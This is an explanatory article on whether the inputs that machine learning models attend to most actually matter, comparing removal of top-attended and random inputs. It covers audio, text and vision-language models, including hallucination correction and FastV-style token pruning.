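Without the accuracy on intact recordings, we can't tell how much removing the less-attended half lowered the accuracy of the model with the attention loss. It may have scored 0.85 on intact recordings, in which case the removal made almost no difference. It may instead have scored 1.00, if the test included only questions it had already answered correctly, in which case the removal lowered its accuracy by 15 points. With half of each recording, the model scored 0.846, which is higher than MAPO's best score on the four benchmarks with full recordings, 79.35%. So the questions in the removal test were probably easier than average, or selected in some way.

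### How many questions were there?

The rounding of the reported accuracies allows an estimate of the sample size, though this is an inference that Xiao and colleagues do not state.

The reported accuracies suggest that the variant with the attention loss was tested on 123 questions and the other variant on 118. A model answers a whole number of questions correctly, so only certain accuracies are possible for a given total. For the variant with the attention loss, 0.707 is 87 out of 123 and 0.846 is 104 out of 123. Seven of this variant's eight accuracies after top-attended and low-attention removal fit a whole number out of 123, and all eight of the other variant's fit a whole number out of 118. Only about one in eight three-decimal numbers fits a given total of this size, so this many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Totals twice as large would also fit, but only if every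 count of correct answers happened to be even. The one exception is unexplained and may be a typing or rounding error.

The accuracies after random removal don't fit these totals, which suggests that they are averages over several draws. Five draws per question is the smallest number that fits. The evidence for five is weaker than for 118 and 123, because more than half of all three-decimal numbers would fit an average over five draws per question. The smallest gap, 0.003, also supports averaging, because with one random draw per question the smallest possible gap above zero would be about 0.008.

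The different totals also matter for comparing the variants. If the totals are right, at least five of the questions for one variant were missing for the other. This could happen if the researchers dropped responses they couldn't score, or if they selected questions by whether each variant had answered them correctly.

### How precise are the gaps?

With about 120 questions, the uncertainty in each gap depends mainly on how often the two removals give different results. If d is the share of questions that the model gets right after one removal and wrong after the other, g is the gap and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

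√((d − g²) / n)

The study does not report d. If d is between 10% and 15% and the gap is small, the standard error is between √(0.10 / 120) = 0.029 and √(0.15 / 120) = 0.035. A 95% interval would then extend about 6 or 7 points either side of each gap. Averaging over five random draws would narrow the interval somewhat, and more disagreement between the removals would widen it.

On these assumptions, most of the gaps could easily be zero. The largest, 0.068, is about 2 to 2.4 standard errors from zero. That would be close to the usual threshold for significance if it were the only gap tested, but the largest of eight gaps is more likely to reach this size by chance than a single gap is.

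It is more impressive that all eight gaps are positive, which is some evidence that attention is selective in this model. If the gaps were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would be positive only once in 256 tries. The actual evidence is much weaker than that because the four budgets for each variant reuse the same questions, and the most-attended 5% of a recording is also part of the most-attended 10%, 30% and 50%. One unusual set of questions could push all four of a variant's gaps in the same direction.

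The evidence from comparing the two halves is stronger. The difference of 17 questions out of 123 is about 2.6 standard errors, even without accounting for the fact that both halves were tested on the same questions, which would probably make the difference clearer. We can be fairly confident that the half with more attention was more useful to the model with the attention loss, but much less confident that the most-attended 5% was more useful to either variant than a random 5%.

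The gaps cannot show whether the attention loss made attention more selective. They range from 0.003 to 0.068, so no two differ by more than 0.065. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.042 (0.03 × √2) if their errors are independent. The largest difference is then only about 1.5 standard errors. Shared questions could reduce that error if they affect both variants in the same way, but the study would have to report results for each question to show this.

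A larger test could settle this. If the removals produce different results on 12.5% of questions, the test would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between the gaps of two variants would take about twice as many questions for each variant.

### Removing the whole recording

Xiao and colleagues also tested how much the answers depend on having the right recording. They compared the fully trained MAPO and GRPO models on four sets of 200 questions from MMAU, a benchmark that covers sound in general, and MMSU, which covers spoken language. Two sets were random. The other two contained only "audio-essential" questions, which the original model had answered incorrectly without audio. For each question, they replaced the recording with silence or an unrelated recording of the same length, or left only the text. The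 table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Questions | Model | Intact | Silence | Unrelated recording | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | MAPO | 71.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| MMAU, random | GRPO | 70.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| MMAU, audio-essential | MAPO | 67.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| MMAU, audio-essential | GRPO | 60.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| MMSU, random | MAPO | 68.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
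| MMSU, random | GRPO | 60.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| MMSU, audio-essential | MAPO | 47.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 |
| MMSU, audio-essential | GRPO | 44.0 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 |

Accuracy fell by at least 18 points in every case, so both models use the recording. MAPO lost 2 to 15 points more than GRPO in all twelve comparisons. The smallest difference is four questions out of 200 and could well be due to chance.

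MAPO's score fell further than GRPO's largely because it started higher. On the random MMSU questions, silence lowered MAPO's score by 32 points and GRPO's by 22.5. Of that 9.5-point difference, 8 points are MAPO's lead on the intact recordings and 1.5 come from its lower score under silence. This still supports the claim that MAPO gets more out of the sound, since its lead disappears when the sound is removed. It is weaker evidence that MAPO has stopped guessing from the text. The random MMAU questions are stronger evidence of that, because MAPO led by only 1.5 points on the intact recordings but scored 5 points lower than GRPO on the text alone.

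We can't tell whether the gaps in the removal test are large or small without knowing which questions it used. On the random MMAU questions, MAPO scored 47.0% from the text alone, and adding the recording raised its score by 24.5 points. On the audio-essential questions, the recording raised it by 55 points. A selectivity gap of 6.8 points would be more than a quarter of the first gain but about an eighth of the second.

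A model's score can depend as much on how the sound is removed as on whether it is removed. On the audio-essential MMSU questions, MAPO scored 25.0% with silence and 5.0% with text only, although neither input held any of the original sound. Part of the reason is that the researchers chose questions the original model got wrong from the text alone, and a model trained from it will tend to repeat those wrong answers when it sees the same text. Silence changes the input slightly, so it can change some of those answers, and some of the new ones will be right. On the random MMSU questions, which were not selected this way, the three methods gave almost the same accuracy. Before comparing the removal test's gaps with those of another study, a reader would therefore want to know whether the test silenced the attended sound or cut it out.

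### Removing the recording partway through the reasoning

The experiment with partial responses, described earlier, shows when the model depends on the sound, which the whole-recording tests don't. Removing the recording after a quarter, a third and half of the response lowered accuracy by 17, 14 and 6 points, respectively.

A model stores a vector for each word of the response it has already written. Vectors computed with the recording present could carry acoustic information that the words don't express, which would make the test unfair. Xiao and colleagues therefore had the model recompute these vectors without the recording. The 95% intervals for all three losses of accuracy exclude zero.

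The model's answers also became less dependent on the recording as the reasoning went on. After a quarter of the response, the model reached its original answer more often with the recording than without it, by 29.5 percentage points. After half, the difference was 9.5 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.5), with the model reaching its original answer 95.5% of the time with the recording and 86.0% without it.

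This gives some support to the idea behind the attention loss, because the recording is still useful after attention to it has dropped. But it also means that the drop is partly appropriate, since the written text now provides much of what the model earlier needed from the recording. The experiment used the original model, before any MAPO training, and only audio-essential questions from a third benchmark, MMAR. It therefore can't show that MAPO made late reasoning depend more on the sound, and the losses from removing audio would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

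The experiment removes the entire recording, so it doesn't test whether the model returns to the particular seconds that it attends to late in its reasoning. Testing that would require removing selected stretches of sound at chosen steps of the response. Xiao and colleagues leave such interventions to future work and say their results do not establish that each reasoning step is faithful to the audio.

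## What have comparisons in text and vision models found?

In text and image models, removing the most-attended inputs has also usually done more damage than removing random ones, but the difference varies widely. In text classifiers from 2019, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the model's answer 5 to 11 percentage points more often than erasing a random one. In an image model from 2026, masking the attended regions left accuracy 41 points lower than masking random ones. The gaps in the audio test were 0.3 to 6.8 points. These studies differ in what they removed, how concentrated the evidence was and how the attention was trained, so a larger gap alone does not mean the attention is more trustworthy.

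### Erasing one sentence from a text classifier

Serrano and Smith tested classifiers that sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating. Their main model used attention twice, first to combine the words of each sentence into one vector, then to combine those vectors into one for the whole document. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and carries information from one word to the next.

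They erased a sentence at the second step by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and this shrinkage alone could change the answer.

For each document, they recorded whether erasing the most-attended sentence changed the model's decision, and whether erasing a random one did. The table gives the percentage of documents with each combination of results. The "only random" figures for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp were calculated by subtracting the other three percentages from 100%.

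| Dataset | Only the top erasure changed the decision | Only the random erasure did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was usually the erasure of the top-attended input (75% of such cases on Amazon and 90% on IMDB). Subtracting the second column from the first gives gaps of 7.4, 10.8, 5.0 and 7.0 points. Chance does not plausibly explain these gaps, because the test sets are large, with between 13,548 and 650,000 documents. Even on IMDB, the smallest, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points, roughly a tenth of the likely error in the audio test.

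But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, so the model can reach the same decision without any one of them. They still found the result surprising, because the model usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

Erasing one sentence removes roughly a quarter of the average Amazon review, which has 4.3 sentences, but only about 6% of the average IMDB review, which has 16.2. Amazon's larger erasure budget may explain why random erasure changed the most decisions there (5.3%). However, the gap was smallest on Amazon and largest on IMDB, where the budget was smallest, so the budget does not explain IMDB's larger gap.

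Serrano and Smith also measured how much each erasure changed the model's probabilities for all the classes, which can detect effects too small to change the decision. Erasing the most-attended sentence had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal attention. But even when one sentence had 0.4 more attention than the other, the difference in their effects was often close to zero, so the ranking of the weights was more informative than their size.

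### Did attention find the smallest set that mattered?

In their next test, they erased items in order of attention until the model's decision changed, then repeated this with other orderings. If changing a decision takes twelve erasures in attention order but four in another order, then a much smaller set of items was enough to change it, and the attention ranking did not put that set first.

One alternative was random order, and another ranked the items by gradient, which is how much a small change in each attention weight would change the model's probability for its chosen class. Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but the gradient ranking often did better still. The study included 16 models with encoders, which mix information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In 10 of them, the gradient ranking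 needed to remove fewer items than attention did to change the decision for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

An attention ranking can therefore beat random order and still place many unimportant items above the ones that matter.

Serrano and Smith found that the choice of encoder made a large difference. They compared recurrent encoders, which carry information across the whole text, with convolutional ones, which mix each word only with its close neighbours. In models that attended directly to words, the decision changed after far fewer erasures with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one. It changed after even fewer in models with no encoder, where the attention ranking generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better. Attention was a better guide to which inputs mattered when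 each vector still described mainly one word.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) argued that attention weights mean little when the vectors they combine are nearly identical, and tried to fix this by changing the vectors. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) give (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the same. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the result from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

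"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" measured how similar a model's hidden-state vectors are within a text. It took the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text, where 1 means that they all point the same way. In ordinary recurrent models, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the paper's datasets. Randomly shuffling the attention weights had little effect on these models' outputs.

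Mohankumar and colleagues then added a penalty for similarity during training. On IMDB reviews, this lowered the similarity measure from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. They repeated the removal test, removing vectors in order of attention or in random order until the decision changed. Attention order beat random order more clearly in the models trained with the penalty. This supports their explanation of why attention rankings had done poorly, but it doesn't show that attention explains the original models, because training with the penalty produced different models.

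The original models also gave a lot of attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, so some of the tokens removed in a top-attended test would have been commas and full stops.

### Masking regions of an image

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports the largest gap. Its model, DLR, answers questions about images in several steps. DLR writes a premise that needs checking against the image, and a small added network, the visual grounder, extracts the relevant visual information. DLR then writes a rationale based on that information. It can repeat these steps before it answers.

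The attention in their test comes from the visual grounder, which starts with 32 learned query vectors, adjusts them to the premise and uses them to attend to the image. The weights from this last step form the attention map. The resulting 32 vectors then enter the language model's text sequence, where they can influence the rationale and the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the grounder to attend to relevant places. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point. Only correct answers could earn a bonus, of up to 0.1, if the grounder's map resembled one from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. In the text classifiers of 2019, by contrast, attention developed only as a by-product of learning the task.

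The removal test used V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual details, such as an object's attributes or the relative positions of two objects. Accuracy was 83.8% on intact images. It fell to 77.7% when Zhu and colleagues masked random regions and to 36.5% when they masked the same number of top-attended regions. They report no confidence interval, but the 41.2-point gap between the two masking conditions is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 6 points even if there were only 100 questions and the two conditions gave different outcomes on 55% of them.

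A large gap between masking top-attended patches and masking random ones is easier to get when questions ask about small details. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a bag that covers 4 of an image's 400 patches, and the experimenter masks 40 patches. With a good attention map, masking the 40 top-attended patches hides the whole bag. Masking 40 random patches hides a tenth of the bag on average, and misses it completely about two times in three.

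By contrast, when the evidence fills the picture, even a perfect map could produce only a small gap. In one of the study's examples, from outside the removal test, the question is the dominant colour of a room with white walls, chairs and a table. Masking any 40 of 400 patches in such an image would leave plenty of white visible.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how many regions they masked, so we can't compare that number with other studies. They also don't report accuracy without an image, which we would need to tell whether 36.5% is close to what the model would score by guessing from the question alone.

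The result is strong evidence that the map highlights regions the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the information reaches the answer through the grounder, because the language model also receives the image directly and masking removes the region from both paths. Masking the regions that SigLIP highlights would be a useful control. If that lowered accuracy just as much, the grounder's attention would be no better at locating the evidence than the SigLIP map used in its training.

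### Zeroing features in text-and-image models

Kim and colleagues compared several rankings with random removal in models that combine two inputs. The models predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries, types of app screen from screenshots and wireframes, and hate speech from tweets and their images. The study used three rankings:

- Attention rollout combines the attention weights from successive layers to estimate how much each input position contributes.
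- Gradient-weighted rollout adjusts this estimate by how sensitive the score for the correct class is to the attention.
- Integrated gradients ignores attention and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real one.

Kim and colleagues set the top 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of features (vectors for individual text tokens or image patches) in each input to zero, and compared the loss in performance with that from zeroing the same number at random. They averaged the losses over the six percentages and three training runs. Removing the top features under any of the three rankings reduced performance more than random removal on every dataset, both in a standard transformer and in their own design. Gradient-weighted rollout was the most effective ranking. They report the average losses only in a chart.

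The researchers' own design lost more performance than the standard transformer when they removed its top-ranked features. They take this as a sign that its explanations are more faithful, but the design could also be more easily disturbed by zeroed features of any kind. Subtracting the performance each model loses under random removal would help separate these possibilities.

A second experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of control. Kim and colleagues took the top 10% of features from each input, formed pairs across the two inputs and zeroed 5% of the pairs. On film genres, zeroing random pairs lowered the score (micro-F1, which combines precision and recall) from 67.9 to 57.0. Zeroing the pairs with the greatest measured synergy, meaning that the two features contributed more together than separately, lowered it to 56.0. Nearly all the damage came from drawing pairs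 from a highly ranked pool, so the 1-point difference tests only whether the synergy score can pick out the important pairs within that pool.

Gradients do not always beat attention. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, removed highly ranked slices of sound from the input to Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model. On their rescaled deletion score, where lower is better, raw attention scored 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.65. Their own method, which combines attention across layers with gradients and gives more weight to sharply focused heads, scored 0.45. They estimate that these scores vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so raw attention's lead over integrated gradients is uncertain. They compared their method with other explanation methods, so their results do not give a selectivity gap.

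### Training the map to match the object

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to focus on the right object and then tested whether removing the highlighted pixels did more damage. They call the highlighted areas attention, but the maps come from Grad-CAM, not from attention weights. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal feature maps according to how strongly each affects the score for a class.

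Their training method uses outlines that mark which pixels belong to the object. It adds a penalty equal to the average heat outside the outline minus the average heat inside, so training pushes the heat onto the object. For example, averages of 0.1 outside and 0.6 inside give a penalty of −0.5, while the reverse gives +0.5. The audio model's attention loss, by contrast, rewarded total attention to the recording regardless of where it fell.

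Hundal and colleagues tested six classifiers on breast ultrasound scans and photographs of pets and flowers. They set pixels to zero, starting with those scored highest on the heat map, and plotted the classifier's confidence against the share removed. Their training method reduced the area under this curve by 13.6% compared with ordinary training. When they started with a blank image and restored the highest-scored pixels first, their method increased the area by 6.4%. Both changes are in the direction expected of a more faithful map.

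The paper gives more prominence to a comparison with classifiers trained to match maps from CLIP, another model that links images and text, where the differences were 39% for removal and 35.3% for restoration. But the CLIP-guided classifiers were a weak baseline. For a ResNet network on pet photographs, the map's overlap with the object's true outline was 2.5% after CLIP-guided training, 10.8% after ordinary training and about 67% with the new method.

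For that network, the overlap was about six times as high as with ordinary training, but the removal area across all networks and datasets fell by only 13.6%. A map can match what a person would mark much more closely without a similar increase in the effect of removing what it highlights.

These removal results compare ways of training a classifier, not the effects of removing highlighted and random pixels. Each method also produces a different classifier, which may react differently to blank pixels. For example, suppose the new classifier has a removal area of 0.30 when highlighted pixels are removed first and 0.50 when random pixels are, while the ordinary classifier has areas of 0.35 and 0.55. The new classifier's area for highlighted pixels is 14% smaller, but the gap between highlighted and random pixels is 0.20 for both classifiers, so the new map would be no more selective than the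 old one.

### When removal corrects an answer

Removing attended inputs can also improve a model's output. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied hallucination in audio language models, where a model describes sounds that are not in the recording. When the model Audio Flamingo 3 described 495 clips, its total attention to the audio was similar for real and invented sounds, though the attention could fall on different positions.

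The model correctly reported running water in one clip, but it also reported a bleating goat that wasn't there. Sun and colleagues silenced the ten positions that the model had attended to most while writing about the goat, then had it describe the clip again. The new description mentioned neither the goat nor the water. In this example, the same stretches of sound seem to have contributed to both the false statement and the true one.

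Sun and colleagues therefore developed a more selective method. It compares the model's internal vectors at the attended positions with vectors from written captions, and flags a reported sound if too few of the matching captions support it. It then silences the positions the model attended to most for the flagged sounds, but keeps those it attended to most for the supported ones. Finally, the model describes the altered recording again.

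The study tested three models on 500 clips each from AudioSet Strong, a collection of labelled recordings. The table compares the study's method with each model's ordinary output. It shows, as percentages, one of the study's two hallucination rates and how much real content the descriptions cover.

| Model | Hallucination rate, ordinary | Hallucination rate, silenced | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, silenced |
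|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7 | 19.4 | 30.5 | 27.8 |

The method reduced hallucinations in the first two models without losing real content, but in the third it barely changed the hallucination rate and coverage fell. On DCASE2019, a second collection with fewer hallucinations, the rate fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points, but coverage for Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 59.7% to 54.7%. These results compare the method with other ways of generating the description, so they do not show how much silencing random stretches of the same length would have reduced hallucinations.

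Corrections like these can hide an effect in a test based on accuracy. Suppose that top-attended removal turns 15 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, while random removal turns 8 from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 9 points with top-attended removal and 7 with random removal, so the selectivity gap is only 2 points, even though top-attended removal changes 21 answers and random removal changes 9.

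### Which differences in gap size can be explained?

The studies vary in almost every part of the design:

| Study | Unit removed | Removal method | Budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and Smith | sentence vector | weight set to zero, others rescaled | one sentence | one random sentence | decisions changed 5 to 11 points more often |
| Mohankumar and colleagues | word vector | removed in order | until the decision changed | random order | clearer advantage for attention after diversity training |
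| Zhu and colleagues | image region | masked | not reported | same number of random regions | accuracy of 36.5% against 77.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | text or image feature | set to zero | 5% to 30% | same number of random features | larger loss for all three rankings |
| Ranjan and colleagues | slice of sound | masked | increasing share | other explanation methods | 0.58 for raw attention, 0.45 for their method |
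| Hundal and colleagues | pixel | set to zero | increasing share | other training methods | area 13.6% smaller than with ordinary training |
| Sun and colleagues | stretch of sound | silenced | ten positions in the goat example | other ways of generating text | hallucination rate 0.3 to 9.1 points lower on AudioSet Strong |

Only the first four rows compare ranked removal with random removal. We can calculate the gap between the two only from the numbers in Serrano and Smith and in Zhu and colleagues.

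The two results probably differ partly because the studies removed inputs at different stages. Serrano and Smith erased a sentence's vector after a recurrent network had passed information between sentences, so the remaining vectors could still hold some of the erased information. Zhu and colleagues masked a region of the image before the model processed it, which removed that region from every later step. The fine visual details and the extra training of the grounder's attention would also tend to widen the gap.

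Comparing the two studies by differences in percentage points, rather than by ratios, also exaggerates the contrast between them. Masking attended regions lowered DLR's accuracy by 47.3 points and masking random ones lowered it by 6.1, a difference of about 41 points and a ratio of nearly 8. In the text classifiers, the differences were 5 to 11 points, but erasing the top sentence changed the decision about twice as often as erasing a random one on Amazon and about five times as often on Yahoo Answers. The ratios are only a rough guide, because one study counts changed decisions and the other measures lost accuracy, and because a ratio becomes unstable when random removal has little effect.

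The two studies differ in all of these factors at once, so we can't say how much each contributes. Testing DLR's base model on the same V* questions, with its own attention weights and the same budget, would show how much the grounder and its training matter. Testing DLR on questions whose evidence fills the image would show how much the small targets matter.

Comparisons within one study are easier to interpret. Serrano and Smith kept the dataset and removal method the same when they changed the encoder, as did Mohankumar and colleagues when they added the similarity penalty, so the changes in their results can be attributed to the models. Differences between datasets are harder to explain, even within one study. The gap on IMDB was twice as large as the gap on Amazon, which could be because IMDB reviews are longer, because they have ten possible ratings instead of five, or because of something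 else about the texts.

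## Does keeping the most-attended inputs work better than keeping random ones?

Keeping the most-attended inputs does not reliably work better than keeping random ones. Some vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, have answered questions better from random parts of an image than from the same number of most-attended parts. The result depends heavily on which layer and words the attention weights come from, and on how far the model has processed the image before the other parts are removed.

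Most of the evidence comes from work on making vision-language models faster. These models turn an image into hundreds of tokens, which every layer of the language model must process. Token pruning saves computation by dropping most of them. When a pruning method keeps the tokens that get the most attention, comparing it with random pruning tests whether those tokens work better than random ones, across thousands of questions.

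### How FastV chooses what to keep

FastV is an early pruning method that many later studies use as a baseline. Chen, Zhao and colleagues proposed it in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) after measuring attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that represents an image as 576 tokens. In the first two layers, image tokens received about half as much attention as tokens in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), but in later layers they received only 0.21% as much. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the later layers could do without many of the image tokens.

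FastV works as follows:

1. Run the model normally up to a chosen layer, such as layer 2.
2. At that layer, calculate the average attention that each image token receives from the other tokens.
3. Rank the image tokens by this average.
4. Drop the lowest-ranked tokens from all later layers, and let the model answer with the rest.

Dropping 75% of LLaVA's 576 image tokens with FastV leaves 144. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues dropped half of the image tokens after layer 2 without lowering average performance. This doesn't show that choosing tokens by attention was better than choosing them at random, because dropping a random half might also have done no harm.

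FastV differs from a keep test on the input itself because it drops tokens only after the early layers have processed them. By then, the question's tokens may already contain information from the dropped ones. This matters little when FastV drops tokens at layer 2 but a great deal when it drops them at layer 20.

### Random tokens did better at layer 2

In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared FastV with random pruning in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also tested a reversed version that keeps the least-attended tokens, and a "window" version that keeps the most-attended tokens within each section of the image. The table shows average performance on eight benchmarks, as a percentage of the model's performance with all 576 tokens.

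| Tokens kept | Most-attended | Random | Least-attended | Most-attended in each window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 89.8 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 93.2 |
| 64 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 61.8 | 87.2 |

Keeping random tokens beat keeping the most-attended ones by 5.2 points with 144 tokens kept and 10.9 points with 64. Keeping the least-attended tokens did far worse than either, so attention could identify tokens that made a poor basis for an answer.

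Wen and colleagues attribute this to position. In 8,910 examples from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects are present in a picture, tokens near the end of the image sequence, which come from the bottom of the image, received much more attention and were kept far more often during pruning. Random tokens cover the whole image, so they usually include part of every large object. If an object takes up 40 of the 576 tokens, keeping 144 at random leaves about ten of its tokens on average, while keeping 144 mainly from the bottom may leave none.

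The window version supports this explanation. Spreading the kept tokens evenly recovered 3.4 of the 5.2 points at 144 tokens and 9.0 of the 10.9 points at 64. It still didn't beat random pruning, so attention showed no advantage even with most of the position bias removed. A fairer control would choose random tokens within each window, which would give both selections the same even spread.

The choice of questions also favoured random pruning. Averaging neighbouring tokens until 144 remained preserved 96.4% of performance, which suggests that a coarse view of the whole image is enough for most of these benchmarks. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image, the model scored 53.6 with the 144 most-attended tokens and 51.7 with 144 random ones, but that advantage disappeared at 64 tokens. On VizWiz, whose questions are about photographs taken by blind people, every method that kept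 144 tokens scored within two points of the unpruned model. This included the method that kept the least-attended tokens, so VizWiz scores hardly show how well a method ranks tokens.

### How much does position distort the ranking?

A small bias in attention can become a large bias in which tokens survive pruning. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, fitted the curve μe^(σx) to the average attention at each position, where x runs from 0 at the start of the image sequence to 1 at the end. For FastV on one benchmark, σ was 0.91, so average attention was about 2.5 times as high at the end as at the start (e^0.91). When they fitted the same kind of curve to how often each position survived pruning, σ was 2.56, so tokens at the end survived about 13 times as often as those at the start. The bias grows because pruning has a cutoff,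 and a modest boost in attention is enough to lift many late tokens over it.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the ranking by dividing each token's attention by the fitted value for its position. Suppose a token near the bottom of the image has an attention of 0.004 and a fitted value of 0.005, and a token near the top has an attention of 0.003 and a fitted value of 0.002. The corrected scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so the token near the top now ranks higher.

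With 128 tokens kept, this correction raised FastV's average score on ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 61.7. Also excluding the blank padding around non-square images raised it to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. The method assumes that the average trend is unrelated to content. If the evidence were more often near the bottom of pictures, the correction would discard useful information, but the higher scores suggest that most of the trend was not useful.

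The study does not compare the corrected ranking with random pruning, but another study's results allow a rough comparison. Corrected FastV scored 59.3 on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, and 83.1 on POPE. In Wen and colleagues' study, random pruning scored 59.0 and 79.4 with slightly more tokens. The two studies' scores for ordinary FastV on these benchmarks differ by less than a point, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that pruning by attention can at least match random pruning once the ranking no longer favours late positions.

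### Why does the advantage disappear in later layers?

In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped 87.5% of the image tokens at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. No method they tested beat random pruning from layer 21 onwards on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, or from layer 24 onwards on TextVQA. The methods included some that rank tokens by attention and others that choose a varied set. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern on three benchmarks at around layers 16 to 20.

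Their explanation is that the later layers no longer need the image tokens. To measure this, they dropped every image token except one at a given layer and recorded the probability of the first token of the correct answer. Then they dropped the remaining image token as well:

information in a token = probability with only that token − probability with no image tokens

If the probability is 0.35 with the token and 0.30 without it, the token's information at that layer is 0.05. In LLaVA, average information on MME fell almost to zero by layer 16, and removing all the image tokens at that layer kept performance close to the unpruned model's. Wu and colleagues call this point the information horizon.

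Past the horizon, keeping the best tokens, random tokens or no tokens gives about the same accuracy, so the comparison can't test a ranking, because even a perfect one would show no advantage.

The explanation fits the MME results in Qwen well. Accuracy was highest when the model lost all its image tokens at about layer 20, and random pruning caught up with the other methods at layer 21. The explanation fits TextVQA less well, because accuracy there was highest when the model lost the tokens at about layer 27, but random pruning had caught up by layer 24. Between those layers, the model still seemed to benefit from image tokens, yet no method chose them better than chance. The image may have mattered too little by then for an advantage to be visible, or the rankings may have become worse.

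Wu and colleagues also ranked tokens by their own information measure. In Qwen on TextVQA, keeping the highest-scoring tokens after layer 21 gave better results than keeping the whole image. This might suggest that a good ranking could still pick out useful tokens at that depth, but the measure uses the correct answer, which ordinary rankings don't. It can therefore favour tokens that happen to push the model towards that answer, whether or not they show the evidence.

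The study recommends choosing tokens carefully in early layers and pruning at random in later ones. With an average of 64 image tokens per layer in LLaVA, FastV alone preserved 60.9% of performance, while FastV followed by late random pruning preserved 77.8%. Dropping all the remaining image tokens late also preserved 77.8%, so the improvement came from how the tokens were divided between layers, not from random pruning. FastV alone could keep only 2% of the image tokens (about 12 of 576) after layer 3, while the combined methods kept 6% after layer 2 and offset this by dropping more later.

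### Does attention become a worse guide with depth?

Pruning deeper in the network usually changes both the layer the attention comes from and how much the model still depends on the image. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by taking attention rankings from different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B but always dropping 90% of the image tokens at layer 2. This saves no computation, because the full model has to run first to produce the rankings, but it is a better test of the attention.

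Rankings based on attention from text improved over the early layers. From layer 8 they preserved more than 95% of the unpruned model's performance, and they stayed reliable through the middle layers but became much worse in the deep ones. The information horizon can't explain this decline, because the tokens were always removed at layer 2, when the model still relied on them. So random pruning catches up in late layers for at least two reasons: the model relies less on the image, and attention becomes a less reliable way to rank the image tokens.

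Takezoe and colleagues also found that attention from the text, or from the last token of the instruction, gave better rankings in almost every layer than attention from other image tokens. Attention from image tokens also rose more steeply towards the end of the image sequence. This complicates comparisons of FastV, because Chen and colleagues describe its ranking as using the average attention from all other tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues describe it as using attention from the last text token.

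Wen and colleagues used Visual Haystack to test whether taking the question into account improves FastV's ranking. In this benchmark, the model has to find the relevant image among several and say whether it contains a certain object. With three images, ordinary FastV, which uses attention from the last text token, scored 58.3%. A version using attention from the last image token, which comes before the question, scored 55.8%, about the same as random pruning at 55.6%. The advantage of using the question is uncertain, because each score has a reported error of about 1.5 points and, with two images, random pruning scored slightly higher than ordinary FastV.

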